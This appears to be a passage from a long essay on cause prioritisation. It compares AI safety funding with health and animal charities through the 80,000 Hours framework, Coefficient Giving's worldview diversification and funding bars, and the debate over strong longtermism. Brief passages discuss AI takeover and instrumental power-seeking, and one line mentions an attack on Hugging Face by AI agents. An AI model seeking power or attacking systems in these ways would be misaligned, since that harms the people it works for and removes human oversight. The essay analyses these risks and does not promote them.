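He starts with health. The world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than the poor in rich countries, so he expects money to go about 20 times as far in helping them. Picking the best health programmes may multiply that by another five, for 100 times the impact of typical work in rich countries. As a check, he compares the over $1 million that American and British agencies will pay to save a life with the roughly $3,000 that GiveWell's best charities need.

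Todd next considers farmed animals, which suffer in enormous numbers while campaigns to end factory farming receive about $400 million a year. One campaign for cage-free eggs cost around $85 million over ten years and, by his figures, spared about a billion hens from cages. He then turns to future generations, and so to catastrophes that would prevent them from existing. In his view, pandemics seem more neglected than climate change, and AI seems more dangerous than either. He concludes that work on AI risk is "plausibly another 100 times more impactful" than work on the best health programmes, because AI risk receives less than 1 per cent as much investment and threatens human existence. In 2016 the claimed multiple was over a thousand, but the comparison was with health in developing countries as a whole.

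Todd's argument for the second hundredfold cites scale and neglectedness but gives no figure for solvability. He estimates that cutting the chance of human extinction by one percentage point is worth 80 million lives, even without counting future generations. Health charities could save that many lives for $240 billion if the cost stayed at $3,000 per life. So AI work would be 100 times as good as health charities for people alive today if it could cut extinction risk by one percentage point for $2.4 billion.

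The early profile's figures give a better result. Doubling a budget of $100 million removed a tenth of a point, which is $1 billion a point, or 240 times as good as the health charities. But Manifund's funders expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. If doubling that larger budget also removes a tenth of a point, a point costs $18.5 billion and the multiple is 13. The framework also sets no duration for the doubling. If removing a tenth of a point takes ten years of doubled spending, the multiple is 1.3, which makes AI research about as cost-effective as bed nets.

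This doesn't refute Todd, who thinks the risk is above 5 per cent and also counts future people, which would raise the value of each point enormously. But the result depends heavily on an input that nobody has measured. Todd grants that progress on AI risk is much harder to observe than progress on health or factory farming. He also applies the neglectedness test to his own conclusion. Far more people work on AI takeover now than in 2015, so he suggests that the right person might do even more good on a stranger problem that only a handful of people work on, such as the moral status of digital minds.

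### Objections to the formula

Critics complain that the three factors aren't independent. A reader who commented on *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* gave the example of a drug that costs $1 billion to develop. Doubling the project's funds pays for 1 per cent of the drug if the project has $10 million, and 10 per cent if it has $100 million. Solvability is therefore ten times higher at the higher level of funding, simply because there is more money to double. But neglectedness is ten times lower, so the product is the same, as it should be when every dollar pays for an equal share of the drug.

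The equation still works when its factors change together, but a person filling in a score sheet may update one factor and not the others. When Problem A's funding rises tenfold, the extra money solves about 17 per cent of the problem, leaving 834 units of good to do. Each doubling still gains 50 units, which is now 6 per cent of what remains. Somebody who updates the scale to 834 but leaves solvability at 5 per cent will estimate that the next million does 0.060 units of good instead of 0.072. That error is small, but it grows if one person estimates scale this year and another takes solvability from an old profile.

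Counting neglectedness twice is a more serious error. If a scorer defines solvability as "how much can we solve with $1 million?", low funding already raises the answer because the cheap opportunities are still available. Adding points for neglectedness then makes Problem B look 20 times as good as A instead of twice as good. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the informal version of its framework makes this mistake easy, and it defines solvability by the effect of doubling resources to prevent it. Someone who calls AI safety "tractable because hardly anyone has tried" and then gives it credit for being neglected is still counting neglectedness twice.

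Work that helps with a problem by accident is also hard to score. 80,000 Hours usually counts only effort aimed directly at a problem when scoring neglectedness, and accounts for other helpful work under solvability. It gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from general biomedical research. A scorer who leaves AI companies' commercial reliability work out of neglectedness therefore has to account for it when estimating solvability.

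Returns may also rise before they fall, as with the half-built laboratories described earlier. A campaign for a new law may achieve nothing until it has enough money to win. 80,000 Hours replies that rising returns are more likely within one organisation than across a whole problem, and that early work on an unexplored problem has extra value because it shows others whether to follow. Uncertainty about how much money is needed also makes expected returns more even. If the campaign is equally likely to need any sum between zero and $100 million, each extra million adds one percentage point to its chance of success, even though the law either passes or fails. This argument is weaker if people know roughly where the threshold is and the field is far below it. A score based on doubling the money would then be very low, even though ten times the money might solve the problem.

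### Objections to ranking whole causes

Defining a cause more narrowly can raise its score. 80,000 Hours notes that malaria will look more pressing than global health, because it is an especially promising part of global health. In the extreme case, a critic can define a cause as helping one poor person who gets no aid. Its funding is zero, so its neglectedness is infinite, yet helping this person is no better than helping a neighbour. The formula breaks down here because doubling zero funding adds no money, which makes solvability zero. In practice, 80,000 Hours assumes that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

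AI risk can be defined just as broadly or narrowly. 80,000 Hours says that fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing the risks. Todd says that about 1,000 people research alignment and control, which tries to make AI systems act as their makers intend, and that tens work on the risk of power grabs with AI. On the neglectedness scale, those three headcounts score about 4, about 6 and between 8 and 10. Each may be right for its own topic, but the scale and solvability estimates have to cover the same topic. It is an easy mistake to pair the danger from AI as a whole with the headcount for one small part.

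Averages over a cause can also hide its best projects. Suppose $20 million of Problem A's $100 million funds work on 400 of the 1,000 units, and doubling that funding would solve 10 per cent of those 400. The next million spent on this work does 2.9 units of good, twice as much as B's, while a million for the rest of A does 0.18. A donor who followed the cause scores would choose B and miss the best option. Differences this large do occur: in the health data that first persuaded Todd, the most effective treatments were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times the median, although he notes that the original analysis overstated the top result.

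When people are choosing a career, their personal fit with a problem also matters. 80,000 Hours allowed up to four extra points for it, so being exceptionally well suited to a problem could count as much as a hundredfold difference between problems. Four points was also the gap at which the organisation became reasonably confident that one problem beat another.

The most fundamental objection is that the scores may be unnecessary. Anyone who fills in all three must already have estimated what extra money would achieve, and could estimate that directly instead. When Todd compares saving a life for $1 million with saving one for $3,000, he doesn't need to know the total size of the world's health problems or the total spent on them. A direct estimate also makes no assumption about doublings. 80,000 Hours agrees that this approach is sensible when there are good data on past programmes and the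 outcomes are similar. It developed the scores for political advocacy, original research and fields where nobody knows yet what works.

AI risk has a good deal of scale, neglectedness and solvability, so the scores are useful there. It is easier to argue separately about how bad the problem would be, how much people spend on it and what twice as much spending would achieve than to argue about what $1,000 buys. The scores suit a first comparison, and can be enough when one problem is far ahead on every factor. But the answer about doubling is a guess until somebody examines whether particular research projects would make a dangerous system safer, which is already most of the work of making a direct estimate.

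## Dividing a foundation's budget between worldviews

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, funds AI safety alongside bed nets, vaccine research, farm animal campaigns and pandemic protection. In global health it directly estimates what a dollar achieves, but it has no estimate that could settle how much should go to AI instead of malaria. It therefore divides its budget among several moral and factual outlooks and judges each part by its own standards.

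### Two tools for comparing causes

Within its work on human health and incomes, Open Philanthropy tries to follow the rule about the last dollar, which requires a common unit. Its unit is the good done by giving one dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. It assumes that a 1 per cent rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so a dollar given to someone who earns $500 a year is worth 100 units. Doubling one person's income for a year is worth 50,000 × ln 2, or about 35,000 units.

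A year of healthy life counts for 100,000 units, or nearly three doublings. The foundation chose that weight after reviewing studies of how people trade money against the risk of death. Most found that people would pay between half and ten times their annual income for an extra healthy year, so the evidence supports a wide range of weights. The foundation thinks its figure may be too low.

This method works when there are programmes to score. For an unfamiliar problem, the foundation looks for outliers in importance, neglectedness and tractability, much as 80,000 Hours does. Its example is lead poisoning. The Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide count of death and illness, attributed about 900,000 deaths and 22 million lost years of healthy life to lead in 2019. Philanthropists were spending about $10 million a year on it, or 45 cents per lost year, roughly a hundredth of the figure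 for malaria or tuberculosis.

Tractability was the hardest to judge, but some cases were encouraging. Researchers in Bangladesh found that a lead pigment used to brighten turmeric was a major source of poisoning. Market tests, work with suppliers and government fines cut the share of contaminated samples from 47 per cent in 2019 to zero in 2021.

Suppose the foundation wants every dollar to do 1,000 units of good. A $10 million programme to reduce lead exposure would then have to save 100,000 healthy years. That is less than half a per cent of what lead destroys annually, so the problem deserves a closer look. The foundation would have to study particular projects to learn whether they would save that many. The size of the problem is also uncertain, since other estimates put lead's toll at 1.6 million or even 5.5 million deaths a year. In 2024 the foundation and its partners launched a $100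 million fund for the work.

### Why the foundation doesn't back a single winner

If the foundation ranked all its causes in one unit, one of them would probably get nearly all the money. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016) illustrates this with bed nets and hens. Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run the foundation, estimated that nets save a year of human life for about $100, and that campaigns against cages give a hen the equivalent of an extra year of life for about a cent. If a hen's year counts as much as a person's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If it counts for 1 per cent as much, they still do 100 times as much, and if hens don't count, they do none. Only a narrow range of weights would make the two comparable.

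The foundation uses "worldview" to mean a set of debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving. It mainly considers three. Under the first, it judges grants by their effect on civilisation's long-term prospects; under the second, by how much they help people in the next few decades; and under the third, by how much they help both people and animals over that period. Most AI safety grants come under the long-term worldview, although the benefits to people alive today could justify reducing a large enough risk.

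A risk-neutral donor might give everything to the worldview with the highest expected value. Karnofsky says the foundation aims to be risk-neutral, but he rejects that conclusion, partly because of diminishing returns. He guesses that in fields such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Suppose one of ten worldviews looks five times as good as each of the others, and a tenth of the budget does one unit of good under each of those others. Giving the whole budget to the best worldview would yield 5 × 2, or 10 units, while splitting it equally would yield 5 + 9, or 14.

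The table extends his example to larger gaps, assuming that multiplying the money by ten doubles the good at every size of budget.

| Advantage of the best worldview | Everything in the best | Equal split | Ideal split | Best worldview's share of the ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 10 units | 14 units | 15.7 units | 53% |
| 20 times | 40 units | 29 units | 43.4 units | 89% |
| 100 times | 200 units | 109 units | 201.7 units | 99% |

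Karnofsky acknowledges that diminishing returns therefore support spreading the budget broadly only if the worldviews look roughly comparable. Someone who accepts Todd's claim that AI work is 100 times as good as the best health programmes would put almost everything into AI. Karnofsky doubts that such gaps are real. Once he allows for uncertainty about how to model expected value at all, he tends to see the plausible worldviews as "in the same ballpark".

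The gap can also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a donor gives 10 per cent credence to the view that a hen counts for 1 per cent as much as a human, and 90 per cent to the view that hens count for nothing. Measured in human lives, a hen's expected weight is 0.1 per cent of a human's, and on Karnofsky's figures the hen campaigns do ten times as much good as bed nets. Measured in hens, a human is worth 100 on the first view and an astronomical number on the second, so the average is astronomical and bed nets do more good. In a 2018 update on its priorities, Open Philanthropy found the human unit more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

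Some people prefer proven charities because they distrust speculative calculations about hens or the far future. The same update points out that a donor who assigns that distrust a probability and puts it into a speculative calculation is reasoning circularly, because relying on the calculation already assumes that the distrust is mistaken.

Karnofsky also argues from fairness. Before finding out which of them would be rich, people with different values might agree that whoever got the money would support everyone's most important causes, up to the point where returns diminish sharply. The rich person would then do perhaps half as much good by their own standards as they could have, but far more by everyone else's standards than if they had funded only one cause.

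Dividing the budget also preserves option value, because a foundation with staff and contacts in several fields can move quickly if it changes its mind. It can also advise donors who hold different views and learn more about its own judgement. If it backs ten long shots and all fail, it has some evidence that it is choosing badly, whereas one failure in a single cause could be bad luck. These benefits depend on size, and Karnofsky doesn't recommend the policy to an individual who gives $100,000 a year.

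### From credences to shares

The 2016 essay left open how much each worldview should get. The 2018 update takes an equal split as a crude starting point, then gives more to worldviews that staff find more convincing or that have more at stake. If staff assign a worldview only 20 per cent credence, but its best grants would do 1,000 times as much good if it were right, there is a case for giving it more than 20 per cent of the money.

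The foundation also imagines bargains between people with different worldviews. Before learning how dangerous the century is, those who care most about the long term and those who care most about the present might agree that the long-term share of the budget should rise if the risk of civilisation collapsing proves high, and fall if it proves low. The foundation can then examine the evidence and divide the budget as agreed.

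Karnofsky would also make exceptions for unusually good opportunities. In the update's example, a donor's best guess about hens implies that cage-free campaigns do as much good per dollar as improving five years of human life, while ordinary health grants improve one year for every $500. Someone then finds a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two years per dollar. The treatment is a thousand times as good as the ordinary health grants, but a donor using a single ranking would still fund the hen campaigns. Karnofsky would fund the treatment, because it gives up a routine amount of good under one worldview for an extraordinary amount under another. Formal rules for combining worldviews exist, but the foundation had not settled on one.

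The update did give some likely allocations. At least 50 per cent of available capital would go to long-term causes, with no separate figure for AI. About 10 per cent would go to "straightforward charity", meaning help for the less fortunate that can be justified without exotic reasoning, such as funding GiveWell's recommendations. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. The 10 per cent for straightforward charity was partly a safeguard against self-deception and partly a costly sign of good motives. Karnofsky thought that less than 1 per cent would clearly be too little for this purpose and more than 50 per cent too much.

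### The bar for global health

A funding bar is the minimum good per dollar that a funder will accept. If the bar is 1,000x, every dollar must do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to somebody who earns $50,000. A health programme meets this bar if it saves a year of healthy life for $100 or less. A funder lowers its bar when it has more money than it can spend on opportunities that meet it.

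| When | Bar | Most it would pay for a healthy year | Main published reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 1,000x | $100 | A level first used in 2019, when it matched GiveWell's best unfunded work |
| 2023 | about 2,100x | $48 | Falling assets, shifts within the portfolio and better opportunities |
| December 2025 | about 2,000x | $50 | More assets and spending, partly offset by better opportunities |
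| July 2026 | about 1,000x | $100 | More future funding expected, and rapid progress in AI |

Outsiders can question these figures because another organisation makes similar estimates. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how the foundation and GiveWell scored samples of each other's grants. The foundation rated GiveWell's grants 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did, but rated its own about three times as highly as GiveWell did. The foundation gave both teams' researchers equal weight and adopted a correction of 1.6, which it calls a "fudge factor". So even in global health, two teams with similar methods can differ threefold in rating the same grants.

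A small change in the bar can move a lot of money. When the bar was rising, the foundation cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million to about $100 million a year (Berger and Oehlsen, 2023). Coefficient Giving later halved the bar and raised the 2026 commitment from $175 million to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). If returns were logarithmic, halving the bar would only double the spending, but the foundation believes that returns fall more slowly for GiveWell's projects, partly because health programmes are easier to expand than research or advocacy.

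### Why AI grants have no comparable bar

Coefficient Giving says that its methods are most developed for global health and that similar principles guide its other work. *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* (2025), by its health and wellbeing staff, gives sample calculations for tuberculosis treatment, cheaper screening, charity fundraising and broiler chickens. It gives none for AI, where nobody can observe how much a grant reduces the risk.

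People have nevertheless proposed funding thresholds, usually in dollars per basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) of reduction in existential risk. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, commissioned by the charity evaluator SoGive, collects several and adds some of its own.

| How the bar was set | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|
| Donors spend all their existential-risk money to bring the risk to zero | $5.4 million |
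| Past cost of the AI safety community, divided by the risk it may have removed | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion |
| One forum user's impression of the available grants | $100 million to $1 billion |
| A project employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to remove all risk | about $3 billion |
| Two estimates based on the lives of people alive now | $3.5 billion, and over $70 billion |
| A value of $200 trillion per world saved, attributed to Open Philanthropy | $20 billion |

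Much of this spread comes from confusing what a reduction in risk is worth with what it should cost. In the essay's example, a pair of headphones brought at least $6,000 of benefit, but paying $6,000 for them would still be foolish because excellent headphones cost less than $500. Similarly, the $20 billion figure seems to be the price below which reducing existential risk would beat global health. A donor choosing between AI grants should look for a far lower price.

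The foundation can use its own health bar to compare AI grants with health grants. Todd's figure of 80 million lives per percentage point of extinction risk equals 800,000 lives per basis point (0.01 percentage points). If each person would otherwise have 40 more healthy years, that is 32 million healthy years, worth $3.2 billion at $100 each. An AI grant that removes a basis point of risk for less than that would beat the health bar, even without counting future generations. Before July 2026 the foundation would pay only $50 per healthy year, which put the limit at $1.6 billion, so the change also made AI grants look better by comparison.

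These bars are hard to apply to a real grant. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that a $36 million Coefficient grant supports Redwood Research, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The grant would have to lower existential risk by about one in 830,000 to meet a bar of $3 billion per basis point, and by one in 1,500 to meet the bar of $5.4 million per basis point. Readers can judge how well Redwood investigated the attack, but they can't infer from that whether the grant achieved either reduction.

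The $5.4 million bar also depends on the donors' wealth. Donors with $10 billion who face a 20 per cent risk could afford $5 million per basis point, and with $20 billion they could afford $10 million, even if AI research were no more effective.

### How AI's share has grown

According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Tuna and Moskovitz started by giving $1 million to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute about a decade ago to help reduce AI risk, then gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017. The 2018 update predicted that work on catastrophic risks would grow. It argued that other philanthropists largely neglected the long-term future, and that if the foundation was right about transformative AI, this was an unusually good time to influence it.

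By 2023 the balance had shifted towards catastrophic risks, which Berger and Oehlsen attributed partly to more opportunities there. A reader of their post asked whether the foundation had been waiting for those opportunities or had changed how it weighed the causes. Either could produce the same totals, but only a change in the weights would mean that the foundation had revised its view of what matters.

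Figures for recent years give a rough idea of AI's share. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports a total of more than $1 billion for 2025. The minimum for 2026 is the sum of Manifund's estimate for AI, the $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, and $150 million for biosecurity.

| Year | AI | Whole foundation | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | over $650 million | at most 26% |
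| 2025 | $351 million to $409 million | over $1 billion | at most 35% to 41% |
| 2026 | about $1 billion expected | at least $2.15 billion | at most 47% |

The AI figures are commitments, not yearly spending. Adding $65 million for biosecurity brings the 2025 share to at most 47 per cent, slightly below the half or more that the 2018 update expected for long-term causes. This doesn't necessarily contradict the update, which described all the foundation's capital rather than a yearly quota, and other grants may also serve the long term. Global health has received the most over the couple's whole history of giving.

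The foundation is growing mainly because it expects more money from Good Ventures and other donors. Its AI grants are growing because it believes AI may soon transform the world, and that belief is also a reason to spend more on malaria now. If AI makes the world much richer, poor countries will need less aid later, so a fixed health budget does more good if spent today.

The money depends partly on the AI industry. Stan reports that the next wave of AI safety funding is on hold until AI companies list on the stock market. Coefficient says much of the future funding it expects depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021. He and Tuna moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million by November 2025, into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to dispel any perception of a conflict of interest.

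### Judgement, missed gains and private reasons

An outsider can recalculate the cost of a healthy year at the funding bar but not AI's share of the budget. The 2018 update proposed a spreadsheet of staff members' credences in each worldview, with a summary of their disagreements, to inform the funders of Good Ventures, who would make the final decision. The posts on the 2026 health budget give conversion factors to two decimal places but no credence for any worldview.

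Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks that supporting GiveWell's safer grants has some extra value as worldview diversification, while his co-author Otis Reid thinks the cost-effectiveness figures already capture the benefits. They also disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Publishing these disagreements is useful, but readers can't tell how much either one changes the budget. Coefficient also says it has deferred more to its donors at Good Ventures, who have long wanted to spend faster.

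Dividing the budget by worldview can also miss chances to do more good. In July 2026 Coefficient argued that if its health bar differed from GiveWell's, it could do more good "for free" by moving money between them. The same would be true of health and AI if both could be measured in one unit. How much good is lost by fixing each worldview's share depends on how fast returns fall. If ten times the money does twice the good, cutting the best cause's budget by 10 per cent loses only about 3 per cent of the good done there. But if that cause is 100 times as good as the alternative, then in the earlier example moving the money loses about 6 units and gains 1.

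The foundation replies that no agreed unit exists, and that a worldview with unusually strong opportunities should get more. Each worldview's share of the budget does change. In December 2025 the foundation expected GiveWell's recommendations to receive a little over 10 per cent of its 2026 giving. Adding $825 million to that plan and changing nothing else would have raised their share to nearly 40 per cent. Karnofsky also accepts doing less total good for the sake of other ethical commitments, as long as the loss is less than about half.

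The number of strong opportunities also depends partly on the foundation. In 2026, Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives. If the project succeeds, there will be more good AI grants to make, which would support giving AI a larger share of the budget. A similar effort in another neglected field might have strengthened the case for that field instead.

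The reasons for particular grants are only partly public. Under the 2018 plan, the foundation sets a fairly stable budget for each field and leaves most choices to specialists, because they know the grantees best. As a result, much of the reasoning stays with the specialists. Staff who fund organisations that promote effective giving say they don't publish their assessments of individual grantees but will discuss them with interested donors.

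In its plans for 2019, Open Philanthropy prioritized documenting the debatable views behind its choice of causes and seeking outside debate about them. It still described worldview diversification as central to its approach when Karnofsky left in 2024. If the foundation published the range of staff credences and the share of the budget that each would imply for AI, outsiders could see how much its views would have to change before it halved or doubled AI's budget.

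## Counting all future generations in the comparison

Coefficient Giving divides its budget partly so that no single worldview gets nearly all of it. A donor without that rule who cares about future people as much as living ones may conclude that nearly all their money should go to reducing existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future value. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) gives the best-developed calculation behind this conclusion. It argues that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, meaning everything from about a century onwards.

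### From future people to lives per $100

They begin with malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives. They treat this as roughly the most that money can do for people in the near future. They leave out farm animals and any effects the nets may have on later centuries.

One way to estimate how many people are still to come is to multiply how long civilisation might last by the number of lives in each century. If humanity stays on Earth for another million years, as a typical mammal species might, with 10 billion lives a century, there will be 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) future lives. By the same method, settling the solar system would raise the estimate to 10²⁷, and settling the Milky Way to 10³⁶. Conscious computer programs could raise it further.

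The largest scenario tends to dominate the expected number of future lives. Even a 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. They repeat the calculation with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ for readers who distrust such scenarios. The 10¹⁴ figure excludes space settlement and digital minds.

For AI, they note that surveys of experts gave a median risk of about 5 per cent, but they assume only a 0.1 per cent chance this century of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. They also assume that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent 1 per cent of those catastrophes, which would lower the risk by one in 100,000. A gift of $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it would lower the risk by one in a trillion.

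| Expected future lives | Lives saved by $100 for AI safety | Compared with nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 40 million times |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times |

Greaves and MacAskill make the same calculation for asteroids and pandemics. With 10¹⁴ future lives, the smallest population they consider, $100 saves 0.00003 lives through asteroid detection and 0.02 through pandemic preparedness, both fewer than it would save through bed nets. AI safety is the only one of the three that saves more lives than bed nets at that population, but its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count the asteroids they have tracked, whereas Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists on what AI safety spending achieves.

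### Which numbers carry the result

Since $1 billion spent on nets saves 250,000 lives, AI safety spending does better if the number of future lives multiplied by the fall in risk per $1 billion is more than 250,000. The table shows how many lives $100 saves for different values of those two numbers.

| Lives at stake | Risk falls by 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |
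|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 10 billion | 10 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10¹⁴ | 100 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 8 billion (people alive now) | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 0.00000008 |

If 10²⁴ lives are at stake, AI safety ranks above bed nets despite any plausible doubt about the research, but if only living people count, it does a third as much good per dollar as nets, even on Greaves and MacAskill's own estimate of how much spending reduces the risk. Their estimate implies that reducing the risk by one basis point costs $10 billion, while an AI grant would have to achieve this for $3.2 billion to match Coefficient's bar for health grants.

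The 0.001 in the table comes from their own example, which assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, a 0.001 per cent risk from AI, and $1 billion that removes 0.001 per cent of that risk. They call this combination unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious and that critics may see the whole argument as a report of the authors' own probabilities. An earlier draft used 10¹⁵ future lives, which would follow from a 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts until the Earth is uninhabitable. *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, a forum post, objects that such reasoning can't be refuted and warns that it would replace many existing priorities with vague and arbitrary projects.

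The result also depends on giving future lives full weight. Suppose we value a life 1 per cent less for each year before it begins, and 100 million people are born every year for ever. The whole future is then worth 10 billion present lives, and $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.01 of a life, less than the same amount spent on nets. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount like this would defeat the argument, but reply that nearly all moral philosophers, and many economists, reject discounting wellbeing merely because it comes later.

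Some people think that extinction does not harm the people it prevents from being born. Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI risk differs from the risk from asteroids, because an AI system that took power, or a dictator who used one, might rule a huge population for as long as civilisation lasts. Safety work could therefore improve the lives of people who will exist whether or not the work is done.

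Even if all this is right, it shows only where the next $100 should go. Greaves and MacAskill aren't sure that their view would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects. They wrote when Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on AI risk, spent under $30 million a year on it. Coefficient alone now expects to give about $1 billion. If 10¹⁴ lives are at stake, $100 saved 100 lives at the earlier level of spending. If the whole field has since grown thirty-threefold and returns are logarithmic, $100 now saves about 3 lives, which is still 120 times as many as it would save if spent on bed nets. Greaves and Tarsney say in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, not the more expansive view.

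### If the danger never ends

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts the longtermists' ethics but disputes their calculations. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that surviving this century is worth little if the next one is just as dangerous.

Suppose every century has a 20 per cent risk of extinction and would otherwise contain 10 billion lives. If we get through this century, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the next, a 64 per cent chance of surviving the next two, and so on. These chances add up to an average of four more centuries, so the expected number of future lives is 40 billion instead of 10¹⁴. On Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the fall in risk, $100 for AI safety would then save 0.04 lives, which is 1.6 times as many as $100 for bed nets would save, instead of 4,000 times as many. If the risk is 1 per cent a century, the expected number of future lives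 is about a trillion and $100 saves about one life.

Thorstad also shows that reducing this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same fraction of one century's value, however high the risk is. Halving a 20 per cent risk is ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as halving a 2 per cent risk, but the future it saves is a tenth as long. So believing that the danger is extremely high doesn't show that reducing it has astronomical value.

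Reducing existential risk could still save lives more cheaply than nets. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's total existential risk by 1 per cent is worth 1 per cent of the century's lives, or 100 million if the century has 10 billion. If $1 billion achieved that cut, each life would cost $10 to save, one 400th of the cost with nets. Greaves and MacAskill assume a much smaller reduction of one in 100,000, which is 0.005 per cent of a 20 per cent risk. Because Thorstad's model removes the trillions from the calculation, the comparison with nets again depends on how much risk a dollar removes.

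He then tries assumptions that favour the longtermist. If each century's value grows with the square of time, cutting a 20 per cent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If people can cut the risk by a tenth in every century at once, but value does not grow, the gain is five-ninths of a century. The gains are large when the danger is temporary, an idea known as the time of perils. The table shows what a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk is worth, in centuries of human life, if the risk is 20 per cent a century until the dangerous period ends.

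| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The person at risk for a weekend should spend heavily on surviving it, but the person at risk for a year will almost certainly die anyway and should try to enjoy the time left.

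### Reasons to expect safety later

Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad thinks this hope is too vague to justify expecting a huge fall in risk. Uniting the world's countries, for example, would make leaders care about everyone instead of only their own citizens. But several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so unity would make survival at most twenty times as important to their leaders.

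Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety, and the risk should eventually fall towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but replies that most of the danger comes from new technology, whereas in Aschenbrenner's model it comes from consumption. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

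Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, agrees that dealing with one risk after another won't be enough and that humanity needs something that reduces many risks at once. Settling other planets might do so, because a single disaster would be less likely to kill everyone. A well-controlled superintelligence might also do so, by managing the remaining dangers. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside as too large a subject for one paper, which leaves a considerable gap in the case against AI safety work.

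Longtermists can also reply that they don't need to be confident that safety will last. If there is a 1 per cent chance that getting through this century leads to lasting safety and 10¹⁴ lives, that chance alone adds a trillion expected lives. AI safety work then saves one expected life per $100, 40 times as many as the same money spent on nets. To bring it down to the level of nets by doubting lasting safety, a critic has to be more than 99.9 per cent sure that it won't come.

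### Cumulative risk and the number of births

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies similar reasoning to other longtermist estimates. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that if the Earth can support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. But those lives are spread over a billion years, so the reduction has to be in the total risk over that whole period. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to bring the risk down to about two in a million per century, roughly 100,000 times lower than the 20 per cent that many longtermists accept.

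The correction changes the ranking in one of Thorstad's examples. In a published model, a $250 billion biosecurity programme cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad added to the model a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century from all causes and assumed that the programme would help only in this century. The cost rose to between $35,000 and $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best health charities.

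He also questions whether births will continue at today's rate. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion people will ever be born after us. AI safety and nets would then do about equal good, because on Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the fall in risk, they break even at 25 billion future lives.

Nobody can forecast births over thousands of years with much confidence. Groups that have many children could become a larger share of humanity, or technology could make raising children easier. Thorstad doubts both, and leaves digital minds out of his population estimates. He also considers a model by Christian Tarsney in which people settle the stars at a tenth of the speed of light. In that model, preventing extinction beats health spending if the risk stays below about 1.3 per cent per century. When Thorstad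 allows each colony a thousand years to grow before it sends out settlers, the limit falls to about 0.15 per cent.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

Greaves and MacAskill base their 0.1 per cent partly on the argument that a superintelligence would gather resources and resist threats, whatever its goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) says this argument needs a much stronger claim than its leading defenders establish. Power may help with many goals, but it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad gives the example that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

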